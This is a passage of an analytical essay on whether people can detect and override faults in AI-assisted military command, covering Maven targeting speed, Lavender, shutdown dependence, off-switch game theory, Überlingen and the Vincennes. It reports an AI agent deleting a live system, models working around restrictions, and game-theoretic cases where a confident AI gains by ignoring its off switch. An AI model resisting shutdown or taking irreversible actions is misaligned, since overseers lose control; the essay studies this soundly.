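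Being outside the chain of command did not guarantee that reviewers could give an effective warning. The Ombudsman depended on officials for information, and Second Sight depended on the Post Office for its contract. The Decoder reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing problems with the American target database in 2020. The military had still not replaced the database when the war began.

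Press reports revealed errors quickly but took longer to end them. *Computer Weekly* published its first article ten years before the Horizon judgment. After Minab, *The New York Times* reported the outdated target data within two weeks, while the official findings stayed secret for months. Reporters also needed insiders who would talk, and an organisation that hides its records from its own staff is harder for outsiders to correct. Cohen's sources said the military was restricting access even to basic information about its operations.

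The military's changes to Maven suggest that an organisation can correct itself without a court order after a disaster it can't overlook, though it is hard to know how much of the change was due to pressure from the press and Congress. Robodebt and Horizon may have lasted so long partly because false debts did not produce a single scene of destruction that everyone could see.

Outside correction works better on a policy than on a single order. A judge can stop a government from averaging incomes next year, but no court or newspaper could have examined the Minab target in the day or two before the launch. The analyst's note had to reach someone who could remove the school from the target list.

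## Time to intervene and means to stop

An officer who detects a fault and is authorized and willing to cancel the order can still fail because the order takes effect too soon or because there is no working way to stop it. AI leaves officers less time to intervene by producing orders faster. It can also weaken the means of stopping them if the same system carries the orders, the cancellations and much of the headquarters' other work.

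### A thousand targets in a day

The war with Iran provides the best public figures on how fast an AI-assisted headquarters can work. In the first 24 hours, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* puts this at ten times what was possible before Maven. A single reviewer working all 24 hours would have had 86 seconds for each target.

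According to GZERO Media (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models such as Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 a day afterwards. Reviewing 5,000 targets for ten minutes each would take about 833 hours, or 104 eight-hour shifts.

These figures don't prove that careful review is impossible, since an army could find 104 reviewers. They also leave out work done before the war. The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* describes how Central Command's intelligence staff compile a database of thousands of possible targets, while weapons specialists, lawyers and planners each handle part of the process. Israeli planners brought a bank of thousands of Iranian targets, each already matched to a weapon. Reviewers may have vetted many of the first day's targets weeks earlier.

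The first day was also unusual. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* gives a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day. At ten minutes each, a day's targets would take only seven shifts. The figure of 5,000 is what Maven could process, not a count of strikes. In Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson adds that AI was not necessarily the reason 1,000 targets were hit on the first day.

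When targets are vetted early, the facts can change before the strike. An Israeli analyst told The Economist that when strikes in Gaza killed civilians, a check often revealed that Hamas had left the building and families had moved in. The army revalidated its targets, but not often enough. The school in Minab seems to have been a similar case. A reviewer with two minutes just before a strike can compare the target with its file, but can't easily find out whether the file is still accurate.

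### Where the saved time goes

Maven's supporters say it gives people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the programme, said staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If software does the collecting, analysts could in principle study each target far longer.

The same software also lets an army employ far fewer analysts. In exercises in 2023 and 2024 that CSIS describes, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000. If those 2,000 spent 3% of their time on analysis, they did as much of it as 60 full-time analysts, three times what 20 people could do. The comparison is rough, since Cukor was not describing that cell and many of its members probably had other jobs. But it suggests that total scrutiny can fall even when each analyst spends much more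 of the day on it.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a conference that a human always analyses the situation. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from a British defence institute, says the degree of human oversight in Iran remains unclear. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) cites the Minab school strike to argue that Maven produced targets faster than people could validate them. The strike is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the error came from a record of the school that people had failed to correct for years before the war. The rush of the first day removed a last chance to catch it.

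Twenty reviewers who spend ten minutes on each target can clear 960 in an eight-hour shift. At a tempo of 1,000 targets a day, the backlog grows by 40 a day, which a few hours of overtime would clear. At 5,000 a day, it grows by 4,040, and the reviewers have to change how they work.

Hill and Gerras (2026), who teach at the U.S. Army War College, write that people in this position tend to take shortcuts, such as bundling many recommendations into one decision, accepting recommendations without the required checks, or changing the system's settings without permission so that fewer cases reach them. An officer who approves 50 targets as a package is still formally in the loop, but knows little about any one of them. Each shortcut clears the queue, so the headquarters appears to its superiors to be coping.

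Hill and Gerras conclude that human approval will not last in high-intensity warfare and that armies will have to let machines make more decisions. They present no measurements, and their argument is strongest where delay is dangerous, as with incoming missiles. It is weaker for targets such as buildings, which will still be there the next day. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. If he is right, a headquarters could often give its reviewers more time by striking less, with little harm to the war effort.

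### Lavender and the 20-second review

The most cited example of hurried approval is Israel's use of a system called Lavender in Gaza. According to Vision of Humanity, Lavender's database at one point identified 37,000 people as potential targets, mostly suspected junior members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. If analysts agreed that someone qualified as a target, a more senior intelligence officer could confirm the strike.

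Hill and Gerras quote a user of Lavender who spent "20 seconds for each target", reviewed dozens a day, and felt he added nothing except a stamp of approval. He had spoken anonymously to +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli outlets that published an investigation of Lavender in 2024. The Israeli army replied that it did not use an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and said its rules required analysts to examine every target independently.

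The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because an army can require an independent examination and an officer can finish it in 20 seconds. Outsiders don't know how many officers worked that way, but the size of the list would have made quick reviews tempting. Reviewing 37,000 people takes about 26 eight-hour shifts at 20 seconds each, and about 770 shifts at ten minutes each.

Twenty seconds might be enough for an officer who already knew the case from other sources, but it is very little time for one relying only on the system's own entry. The American military may have a milder version of the problem. Manson describes an artillery targeter who distrusted Maven at first and later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the machine had picked each target.

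### Who can stop the system, and how

An officer with enough time to intervene also needs a working way to stop what the system has started. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. They accept that people can often disconnect a model that runs on known machines, but other people and systems may have already acted on its output.

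Control over shutting down an AI may be split among several organisations. Palantir builds Maven, Amazon hosts it, and Anthropic supplied its language model. Within the Pentagon, two offices shared responsibility for Maven from 2022 until a memo in March 2026 made one of them solely responsible. A regional commander who wanted to shut Maven down would probably have to persuade people outside the chain of command. It would usually be quicker to cancel Maven's orders and leave it running.

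The cancellation may also have to travel through the system that produced the order. A Maven user can choose a target, assign an aircraft to it, order the strike and watch the result on one interface, which Stanley said had replaced eight or nine separate systems. Suppose headquarters sends convoys both their orders and their cancellations through its planning system. A fault could make the system lose a cancellation but list it as delivered. If headquarters shuts the system down before sending the cancellation, it loses its only channel to the convoys. An ordinary radio would solve both problems, as long as somebody keeps the list of frequencies outside the planning system.

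Shutting down an AI does not recall orders that people have already received. The Economist reports that Central Command's air tasking orders typically extend two days ahead. If a commander switched Maven off, nearly 700 strikes could remain in orders already sent, at the campaign's average of 342 a day. Staff would then have to either find the faulty strikes, probably without their usual search software, or cancel them all, including the sound ones.

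Some actions can't be recalled. Crews can redirect newer Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight, but nobody can call back a ballistic missile. Software can do irreversible things even faster. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025. The agent chose to delete the live system and rebuild it as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage. Switching the agent off after the deletion would not have restored the system.

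Staff also have to be able to do the work by hand while the system is off. A targeting cell of 20 people that lost Maven, and whose members each worked at the old cell's pace, would produce about 1% as much. The army could bring in more people, but they would need training and the older tools, if those still existed. For this reason, Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and rehearsed transitions. Rehearsal is hard for services that can't pause. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, note that critical infrastructure, such as power and water, runs continuously and its operators have few opportunities for testing.

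### How dependence raises the cost of stopping

As people lose the ability to work without a system, they can keep every right to switch it off and still find that they never have a good enough reason. Suppose headquarters suspects a malfunction. It should shut the system down only if

*q* × *H* > *C*

where *q* is the chance that the system is malfunctioning, *H* is the harm that a shutdown would prevent if it is, and *C* is the cost of working without it. Set *H* at 100. In the first year, when staff still remember the old methods, *C* might be 5, so any suspicion above 5% is enough to justify a shutdown. By the fifth year, *C* might be 60. A doubt and a scout's report that together made a fault 42% likely would have justified a shutdown in the first year, but not in the fifth. If *C* ever rises above 100, headquarters should keep the system running even when it is certain of the fault.

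A real headquarters couldn't measure these quantities so neatly, and it might be able to switch off one function at a time. But losing Maven seems to be getting more disruptive. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and more than 100,000 by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that the Pentagon now also uses it for logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budget data. An officer who shut Maven down to stop faulty targeting recommendations might therefore interrupt fuel deliveries as well, unless the functions could run separately.

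Most of the Pentagon could still manage without AI. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* that its AI use was growing quickly in June 2026, but that fewer than half of its employees used it. 100,000 users are only a few percent of a workforce of roughly three million. But these figures are a poor guide to the headquarters that plan strikes, which probably depend on Maven far more than the average office does.

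Officials' public statements can make a shutdown politically harder. According to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes*, the Pentagon's AI chief called the uninterrupted operation of the chatbot Grok a matter of paramount national security. Officials may exaggerate how much they need a tool, but one who has said this in public would find it awkward to order a shutdown a week later over a suspicion.

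Dependence may also make faults harder to notice. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in security and AI and found that operators review an AI agent's output less critically as it proves useful, and gradually hand it decisions they never meant to give up. In the inequality, *C* rises while people collect less of the evidence that would raise *q*.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the American government tried to remove an AI model from its military systems in the middle of a war. Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, and Claude supplied Maven's language abilities. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. When they renegotiated their contract, the Pentagon demanded the right to "any lawful use" and Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then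 labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court, with mixed early results.

The military kept using Claude in Iran. Responsible Statecraft relays a Washington Post report that the Pentagon would not phase it out until it had found a replacement. RUSI describes the separation as disentangling equipment, people and knowledge, rather than "unplugging" a program. Trump had the authority to remove Claude and was plainly willing to use that authority, but he had no quick way to do it, although the six-month deadline suggests that his administration expected removal to take time.

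Accounts differ on how much Maven would have lost without Claude. Bloomberg's sources called Claude central to it. Defense One considers Claude an add-on, because Maven could combine data and assess damage before it had any language model, and Claude helps the other parts work together instead of recommending targets itself. Manson's figures are compatible with both views, since they imply a serious loss but not a shutdown. If they are right, Maven without a language model would process about 1,000 targets a day instead of 5,000.

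*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Emil Michael, who oversees the Pentagon's technology, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and would never be again.

Wei and Shu (2026) make the general case for this approach in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*. They argue that a supplier can affect what an army can do by updating its model, restricting its use or threatening to withdraw it. They propose treating models as replaceable parts. The state would own the software layer that decides which model gets which task, what happens when a model is unavailable, and which outputs go to a person for approval. The proposal is conceptual, and nobody has tested it in a working headquarters.

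Replaceable models would make an override less disruptive when the fault lies in a model. If headquarters notices that one has started to misread reports, it can switch to another and keep working, so *C* stays low. Switching would not help when the fault is in the data, such as an outdated target list, since all eight companies' models would use the same data. It also does not make Maven itself replaceable, because Palantir still supplies the platform that the models plug into. Kane and Chaudhry add that the Pentagon has not expanded its capacity for evaluation to match the number of suppliers. In an emergency, officers could therefore switch from a model whose faults they know to one with unknown faults.

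Although having more suppliers makes it easier for the Pentagon to stop a model, it also weakens a check from outside the chain of command, because one company's refusal is less likely to block a dangerous use. Suppose each company has a 50% chance of refusing a particular use, independently of the others. A sole supplier would block that use half the time. With eight suppliers, all of them would have to refuse, which would happen only 0.4% of the time (0.5⁸). People who think elected governments should set the limits on military AI will see this as an improvement, and a company's refusal could block a sound order as well as a faulty one.

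### The off-switch game

So far, the system has done nothing to keep itself running. A sufficiently capable one might, even without a survival instinct, because it can't achieve its goal once it's switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a simple model to work out when a machine would have a reason not to disable its off switch.

In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person, who either allows it or presses the off switch. Its aim is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain how much the person would value the action. Switching off has a value of 0. The robot's incentive to wait is

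Δ = expected value of waiting − expected value of its best alternative

For example, a planning system is about to order a convoy over a mountain pass. It estimates a 60% chance that the order is worth 10 to headquarters and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Issuing the order at once is worth 2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). If the system waits for an officer who always judges correctly, the officer will allow a good order and stop a bad one, so waiting is worth 6 on average (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0), which is 4 more than issuing the order at once.

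The gain disappears as the system becomes more certain or the officer less reliable.

| System's estimate that the order is good | Value of acting at once | Gain from waiting for a perfect officer | Gain from waiting for an officer who is wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | −0.5 |

In this example, the system should wait only if the officer's error rate is lower than the system's estimate of the chance that its own order is bad. If that estimate is 1%, the system should not wait even for an officer who is wrong only 5% of the time.

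Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find a similar pattern when they assume a more realistic kind of error, in which people mostly go wrong when little is at stake. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. Later work has reached compatible results. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also finds that a robot has less reason to allow shutdown if it is too certain what an irrational person wants, while one that is too uncertain asks so often that it is not much use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the person is not fully rational, a robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

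Within the model, the car is right to ignore the toddler. But a system can be just as certain when it is wrong. A planning system with a false record of an intact bridge might put the chance that its order is good at 99.9%. Like the car, it would then have reason to ignore the engineer who has seen the ruins. An AI commander would probably have a record of many good orders and of cases in which officers had wrongly overruled it. Both would make it more likely to act without waiting.

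Designers can't fix this just by making the system more uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that uncertainty beyond what the evidence justifies makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from, which is very large for a system that plans for a whole army.

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that a robot may do best to avoid shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational. In their example, an AI has code for deleting a person's files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the AI knows which system the code suits. If the AI always asks before running the code, the average payoff is 1. The average rises to 1.75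 if the AI asks only about code for the new system, which could crash an old computer. It runs code for the old system without asking, because that code at worst fails harmlessly.

Garber and colleagues also proved that if the person knows everything the AI knows, the AI can always defer without loss, and that if the AI knows everything the person knows, it never needs to defer. A headquarters that sees only the reports its AI has already read is close to the second case. The engineer at the bridge has information the AI lacks, so the AI could benefit from asking the engineer even if it has little use for the general's opinion. But in some versions of the game, when the person has more information, the AI's best strategy is to defer less often.

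In all these models, the machine and the person have the same underlying goal. A system that is certain its goal is to minimise vehicle losses, and that treats the people below it as obstacles, would have a strong reason to disable its switch. Real AI systems also do not calculate Δ before they act. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping. So headquarters has a reason besides breakdowns to keep a radio that its planning system can't control.

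## When deferring to the system is right

People who can override an AI system can also cancel orders they should have left alone. If the system is right more often than the people below it, frequent overrides will add more errors than they remove.

The operator who doubts 80% of faulty orders and 5% of sound ones would make far fewer mistakes by obeying every order than by cancelling every one they doubt. If 100 out of 100,000 orders are faulty, obeying them all would mean 100 mistakes, while cancelling the doubtful ones would mean 5,015.

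An officer who is good at the job can still be wrong in most disagreements with the system. Suppose a convoy can take one of two roads. The officer picks the better road 90% of the time and the system 99% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the system is right 11 times out of 12. To improve on the system, the officer needs some way to recognise the one disagreement in 12 where it is wrong, such as having seen that a bridge on its chosen road is broken.

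Sparrow and Henschke make a moral argument from the same premise. Once an AI performs well enough, they write, soldiers who put their own judgement above the AI's endanger themselves and the people around them, and make their unit less effective. The argument is strongest for a soldier who sees only a silhouette where a drone's camera shows a rifle, and weaker for the engineer at the bridge, who has information the AI lacks. Sparrow and Henschke do not specify how good the AI must be, or how a soldier could tell whether it is good enough.

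They also discuss objections that greater accuracy would not answer. One comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that people must never treat others merely as tools. It is hard to see how a machine could respect people in this way. Another comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people are unfree if they live under arbitrary power. A machine that cannot give and answer reasons may always exercise such power. Sparrow and Henschke still sense something wrong in letting machines send people to their deaths, but they reply that soldiers under human commanders are in much the same position. A working override would partly meet the republican objection, because somebody could demand reasons and cancel the order. This is a reason to keep the override even where people should rarely use it.

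### A threshold for refusing

The sum that a self-interested captain does before refusing also works when it counts the harm to everyone affected. A subordinate should refuse an order if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

where *p* is the chance that the order is faulty, *H* is the harm of obeying a faulty order, and *C* is the cost of refusing a sound one. Put another way, *H* must be more than (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* times *C*. For an operator with nothing but a doubt, *p* is 1.6%, so the harm has to be about 62 times the cost.

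| What the operator has to go on | Chance of a fault | How many times *C* the harm must be |
|---|---|---|
| The usual rate of faults | 0.1% | 999 |
| A doubt | 1.6% | 62 |
| A doubt, and a scout who reports a problem | 42% | 1.4 |
| A doubt, and two independent scouts who report a problem | 97% | 0.03 |

Most routine orders fall well short of 62. A crew wastes a day whether it resurfaces the wrong road or refuses to resurface the right one, so it should report its doubt and get on with the work.

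Now suppose a gun crew has the same 1.6% doubt about an order to shell a building, and a faulty order would kill 100 civilians. Firing without checking would then lead to 1.6 expected civilian deaths. If the target is supposed to be an empty depot that will still be there tomorrow, waiting an hour to check does almost no harm, so the crew should wait. But if it is supposed to be an enemy gun position that would kill ten soldiers in that hour, waiting would lead to about 9.8 expected deaths, and the same doubt no longer justifies it.

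In both versions the crew is choosing whether to obey now or later, and obeying later usually does much less harm than refusing outright. The hour also gives a scout time to report. But subordinates who don't know the reason for an order, like the engineers who had not heard about the flood, can easily underestimate *C*.

### Two instructions over Überlingen

Aviation has settled who should defer in one narrow situation, when two aircraft are about to collide. Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft and instructs the pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew is instructed to climb and the other to descend.

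On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau BFU, reconstructs what happened. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while his colleague rested. Technicians had switched off the main telephone system, and his screens had lost their visual warning of conflicts. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes ahead and tried to phone Zurich, but could not get through.

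The Zurich controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's captain obeyed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew had already started to descend and continued. A copilot with no assigned role on the flight pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, but the pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who didn't know about the TCAS instructions, repeated his own, and the planes collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

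The controller's order was late, but according to BFU it would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. If both crews had followed TCAS, that should have worked too. Instead, one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, and the aircraft collided. TCAS could reverse its instructions if a crew did the opposite, but the two aircraft never met its conditions for doing so, which included a height difference of more than 100 feet.

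The rules at the time were contradictory. International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) rules left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". The Tupolev operator's manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, yet also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction. Three months after the accident, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller said. Under ICAO's rules, pilots must now follow the TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must not manoeuvre the opposite way.

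The refusal threshold explains why this is a good rule. The aircraft were closing at more than 700 knots in the dark, too fast for either crew to avoid the other by sight, so a pilot had, as the investigators put it, "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". Refusing a sound instruction could also be fatal, because the other crew was relying on it. But TCAS only chooses between up and down for less than a minute, and then the controller takes over again. The case for obeying it does not apply to a system that plans a campaign, whose subordinates often have time and information of their own.

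### What the Vincennes's computer showed

People often cite the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 as a case of excessive trust in a machine. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it fired two missiles at the Airbus, flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed about 290 people. Kania writes that the ship's Aegis radar and fire-control system misidentified the airliner as a fighter, and that the crew trusted Aegis too much to challenge it.

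The official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), found nearly the opposite. Investigators compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew had reported or remembered.

| | Aegis data | Crew's reports and recollections |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to about 13,000 feet at launch | Descending, with several recalling about 7,800 feet |
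| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | 445 knots |
| Transponder | One code, in the mode civilian aircraft use | Also a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Course | Inside its air corridor, about 3 nautical miles from the centre | Veering into an attack position |

A crew member labeled the airliner an F-14 after picking up a military code, which probably came from an aircraft on the ground. He had pointed the device that queries transponders at Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield, and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. Another operator then kept announcing that the plane was descending while his own display showed it climbing. Investigators suspected that stress had led him to fit the data to the attack he expected. The officer advising the captain had the correct altitude on his console but did not check it, and later explained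 that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. One officer called out that the plane might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him.

The inquiry concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. It is unclear how likely that was. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because the aircraft was closing on the ship and had not answered warnings, and the captain had less than five minutes to decide. The American military was also investigating itself and had an interest in defending Aegis. However, operators on a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had independently seen the civilian code and the climb.

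Aegis did have faults. Its large screens could not show altitude, and the device that queried transponders did not automatically follow the aircraft an operator had selected. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* reports that the computer had also changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and given 4474 to an American jet. When the captain asked about 4474, he got accurate information about the jet, which was descending at 450 knots. The 1988 inquiry ruled out a mix-up in which two aircraft share a track number, but its timeline records an operator calling up 4474 at 448 knots, 110 miles away.

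Too much trust in Aegis may have mattered more on the Sides. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, her captain judged the contact to be an airliner but kept this to himself because he assumed the Vincennes had better information. The official inquiry records only that he considered it no threat.

The crew's errors also reached the top of the chain of command. Crowe first told the public that the aircraft had been diving, flying at over 500 miles per hour and outside its corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared these claims with the inquiry's findings, which contradicted all three.

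The case supports checking a colleague's alarming report against the instruments, but it is weak evidence for letting a machine decide, because Aegis never produced a judgment about what the aircraft was. An AI that weighed the unanswered warnings, the shared airfield and the aircraft's approach might have fired too.

### When people give the orders

A person who overrides an AI commander is giving it an order, so its designer has to decide whether it should always comply. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models this choice. In each round, a person orders an action, and the machine either carries it out or picks another. The person knows what they want but sometimes orders the wrong thing, though serious mistakes are rarer than small ones. The machine doesn't know at first what the person wants and infers it from the orders so far.

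The gain from letting the machine choose is

Δ = expected value of the machine's choice − expected value of the action ordered

A machine that always obeys has a Δ of zero. Milli and colleagues proved that the best possible machine never does worse than zero, and that it obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake. With a person who makes mistakes, blind obedience gives up a possible gain. An officer who has chosen the safer road 50 times might confuse two road numbers and order a convoy into a minefield. An obedient system would send the convoy there, while one that had learned what the officer wanted could choose the safe road.

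The proof assumes that the machine's model of people is right. In simulations, a machine whose model left out something people cared about disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. For example, a planning system might account for time, fuel and lost vehicles but not villagers' lives. If an officer kept cancelling routes through crowded markets, the system would treat the cancellations as mistakes, since they waste time and fuel, and would ignore the overrides that matter most. In the simulations, adding irrelevant features to the model did much less damage. The machine still did better than one that always obeyed, and it erred on the side of obedience.

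Milli and colleagues also tested a safeguard. The machine obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it would have followed each one with no other evidence. If the answer is often no, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. The safeguard helped when the model was missing features and did little harm when it wasn't. The simulations used random tasks rather than real people, but they support the paper's advice that machines should lean towards obedience for now.

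Much the same reasoning applies to people under an AI. Unless the AI is perfect, a captain who obeys blindly wastes any knowledge they have that the AI lacks. But a captain who has misunderstood the plan's purpose is like the machine with the missing feature, and would often do better to obey.

### What an average hides

The case for deference relies on a system's record, which usually averages easy and hard conditions together. Suppose 10 of a system's 10,000 orders are faulty, the familiar rate of one in 1,000. Five of the faults are among 9,900 routine orders, and the other five are among 100 orders issued in unfamiliar conditions, such as the first days of an enemy's new tactic. An operator's doubt is as informative as before.

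| Conditions | Rate of faults | Chance of a fault, given a doubt | How many times *C* the harm must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| All orders together | 0.1% | 1.6% | 62 |
| Routine | 0.05% | 0.8% | 124 |
| Unfamiliar | 5% | 46% | 1.2 |

An operator who used the overall average would refuse too readily on ordinary days and obey far too readily on strange ones. Even if strange conditions also made the operator doubt 20% of sound orders, refusing would be justified if obeying a bad order did only about five times as much harm as refusing a sound one.

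The fault rate that matters, the one in unfamiliar situations, is hard to measure because such situations are rare by definition. If a system has handled 20 of them without a fault, its true rate could still be as high as 14%. War games can supply more cases, but only ones that somebody has imagined.

The average fault rate is even less useful when a system faces an enemy. Kania notes that opponents could deliberately fool image-recognition systems or poison the data that an AI relies on. Unlike bad weather, an enemy looks for a system's weak points and will use any it finds again and again, so last year's fault rate may be a very poor guide to how often the system will fail tomorrow.

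### The same mistake everywhere

A system at the top can also repeat one mistake throughout the chain. Suppose 300 convoy captains choose their own routes each day, and each independently chooses badly 2% of the time. About six convoys a day go wrong, and almost never more than 15. An AI that routes all 300 by the same method might be right on 99 days out of 100 and wrong about every convoy on the remaining day. It averages three bad routes a day, half as many as the captains, but an army that can absorb six lost convoys every day may not survive losing 300 at once.

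Some systems work because everyone follows the same logic. TCAS can keep two aircraft apart only if both crews do so. Convoys on separate roads have less need for uniformity, so they gain less from sharing a planner, but they are just as exposed to its faults.

A shared fault also changes the calculation for a single captain. If obeying a faulty order and refusing a sound one would each delay one convoy by a day, a mere doubt does not justify stopping. But if the captain's report would let headquarters catch the same fault in the other 299 convoys, stopping could prevent 300 times the delay it risks, well above the 62 times needed to justify it. This works only if headquarters can investigate with little disruption, for instance by sending one scout to one bridge. If it has to halt all 300 convoys, a false alarm causes 300 convoy-days of delay as well, and the captain should keep driving.

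## Rules and designs that keep override possible

How easily people can override a machine depends partly on the training, default settings and written rules of the organisation that uses it. A measure that helps with one of the five conditions may do nothing for the other four.

### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors towards them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a Georgetown University study, compared the two systems' operating modes and found that each mode on one had a close equivalent on the other. Operators of either system can identify an aircraft by hand, let the system pick out threats and then decide whether to fire, or let it fire by itself at anything that meets set criteria. Even in the last mode, a person can halt the engagement. The main differences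 were in how the Army and the Navy used these modes.

| | Army's Patriot | Navy's Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Official preference | Automatic firing was the default in 2002 guidance | Decisions by sailors |
| Who identifies an aircraft | Mostly the system | Several qualified sailors, who can do it by hand even in an autonomous mode |
| Training | Rote drills | Manuals that warn of equipment failures and stress the crew's responsibility |
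| Worst failure described | Two friendly aircraft shot down in 2003, three dead | An airliner shot down in 1988, about 290 dead |

The Army chose its default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. But operators also trusted the system out of habit in slower modes. In some of the 2003 incidents, a person had to confirm the target before Patriot could fire, and confirmed a wrong one.

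After the first shootdown, of a British Tornado, the Army tried to restore human control by keeping launchers on standby, so that firing would require a deliberate step. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, a tactical director then ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, and the system automatically engaged a second friendly aircraft. The director either did not know the order would have this effect or forgot under pressure. The Army had not made sure its officers understood how the standby setting worked.

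The comparison is good evidence that an organisation can shape how far people rely on a machine, but poor evidence that the Navy's approach is safer. The two services faced different threats, nobody has published error rates for both, and the Vincennes crew misread a system that was displaying the right data. Under a 1991 Navy training manual, crews who were short of time and did not receive the correct identification signal from an aircraft also "must assume that the contact is an enemy". Sailors trained to doubt their equipment could still have followed that rule and shot down an airliner. An organisation that wants people to question a system must therefore also decide what they should do when they remain unsure.

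### Making faults easier to notice

A common response to inattention is to add warnings. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars because drivers were relying too much on automated steering, and updated the software to make alerts more prominent. Kahn and colleagues report that drivers could easily ignore the accompanying instructions, and that the American road safety regulator opened an investigation into the fix four months later. Warnings are easy to add, but commanders in the Iran war had reportedly ignored alerts about old target data too.

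Evidence that does not pass through the AI is more promising. Headquarters could send scouts to a few bridges chosen at random, even when nobody doubts the orders about them. Suppose a wrong setting makes one bridge order in ten faulty, and scouts check two orders a day and report a problem with 90% of the faulty ones. After ten days, there is an 85% chance that at least one scout has found a problem (1 − 0.91²⁰). If the system issues 50 bridge orders a day, about 50 faulty ones will have gone out in those ten days, so random checks are better at ending a persistent fault than at stopping any particular order.

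The scheme takes two scouts' work each day and the discipline to keep their reports separate. Busy staff would be tempted to feed the reports into the AI and read its summary instead. No controlled trial has tested such a scheme in a headquarters. The best support comes from cases such as the false alarms of June 1980, when officers had sensor data and a telephone line that did not depend on the faulty chip.

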